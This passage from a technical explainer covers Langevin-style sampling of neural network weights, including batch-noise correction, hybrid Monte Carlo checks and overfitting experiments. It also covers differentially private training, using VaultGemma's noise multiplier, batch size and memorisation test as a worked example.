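Estimating the LLC requires samples only from the neighbourhood of one minimum, whereas Zambon and colleagues aim to sample the Gibbs distribution of the whole network, using batch gradients. Their method adds momentum to the Langevin dynamics, estimates the variance of the batch noise in each weight's gradient, and reduces the added Gaussian noise by that amount so that the total noise matches the chosen temperature. It also gives each weight a fictitious mass, chosen so that batch noise is only a few per cent of the total, which makes the correlations between different weights' batch noise negligible.

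To check the method, they compared it with hybrid Monte Carlo, which uses full gradients and an accept-or-reject step and is exact in the long run. On a network with 11,160 weights, the two methods agreed to about 2% on the loss, the size of the weights and the training error. Both started from weights already trained with Adam, so the agreement does not show that either method found all the important regions. With about a million weights, one move of hybrid Monte Carlo took almost an hour, while one step of the new method, including its noise estimate, took about a tenth of a second.

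They trained the larger network on 5 million artificial examples in ten classes, about a tenth of which lie closer to the wrong class. At β = 10 million, the network overfitted, with an error of 1.4% on the training set and 17% on new data. At β of about 5 million, the training loss rose abruptly and the error on new data fell. This transition is close to β = n, where the Gibbs distribution is the Bayesian posterior. The sampler's best error on new data was 11.3%, compared with 11.2% for Adam with early stopping on a validation set. The sampler could be run without a validation set because its error stayed level for as long as it ran.

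Zambon and colleagues also tested FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, after compressing each image to 100 binary numbers. Langevin sampling and Adam both took about 30 seconds to reach their lowest error. The error from sampling then stayed at about 20%, while Adam began to overfit. These experiments support using Langevin training to guard against overfitting in small fully connected networks, but they do not show that it finds better solutions than Adam.

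### Differentially private training

At large scale, Gaussian noise is mainly added for a different purpose, to protect the training data. A training method is differentially private if changing one example in the dataset changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny δ. Abadi and colleagues introduced the standard algorithm for neural networks in 2016. At each step, it clips every example's gradient to a length of at most C, sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to each coordinate of the sum, and divides by the batch size. The number z is called the noise multiplier.

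The update looks like SGLD, but shortening the gradients changes their average, so the weights do not in general approach the Gibbs distribution of the training loss.

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights trained entirely in this way. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The noise multiplier was about 0.61, and each batch contained about 518,000 sequences. The noise in the average gradient therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ C per weight and a total length of about 0.04C. With batches of 1,000 sequences and the same multiplier, its length would be about 19C, far longer than the average gradient can be. Private training of large models needs very large batches because the total length of the noise grows with the number of weights.

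The loss in quality is large. Google described VaultGemma's performance as comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier, such as the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2. However, the model showed no detectable memorisation when Google prompted it with the first 50 tokens of training passages and looked for the next 50. The privacy guarantee covers single sequences, so a fact that appears in many of them has weaker protection.
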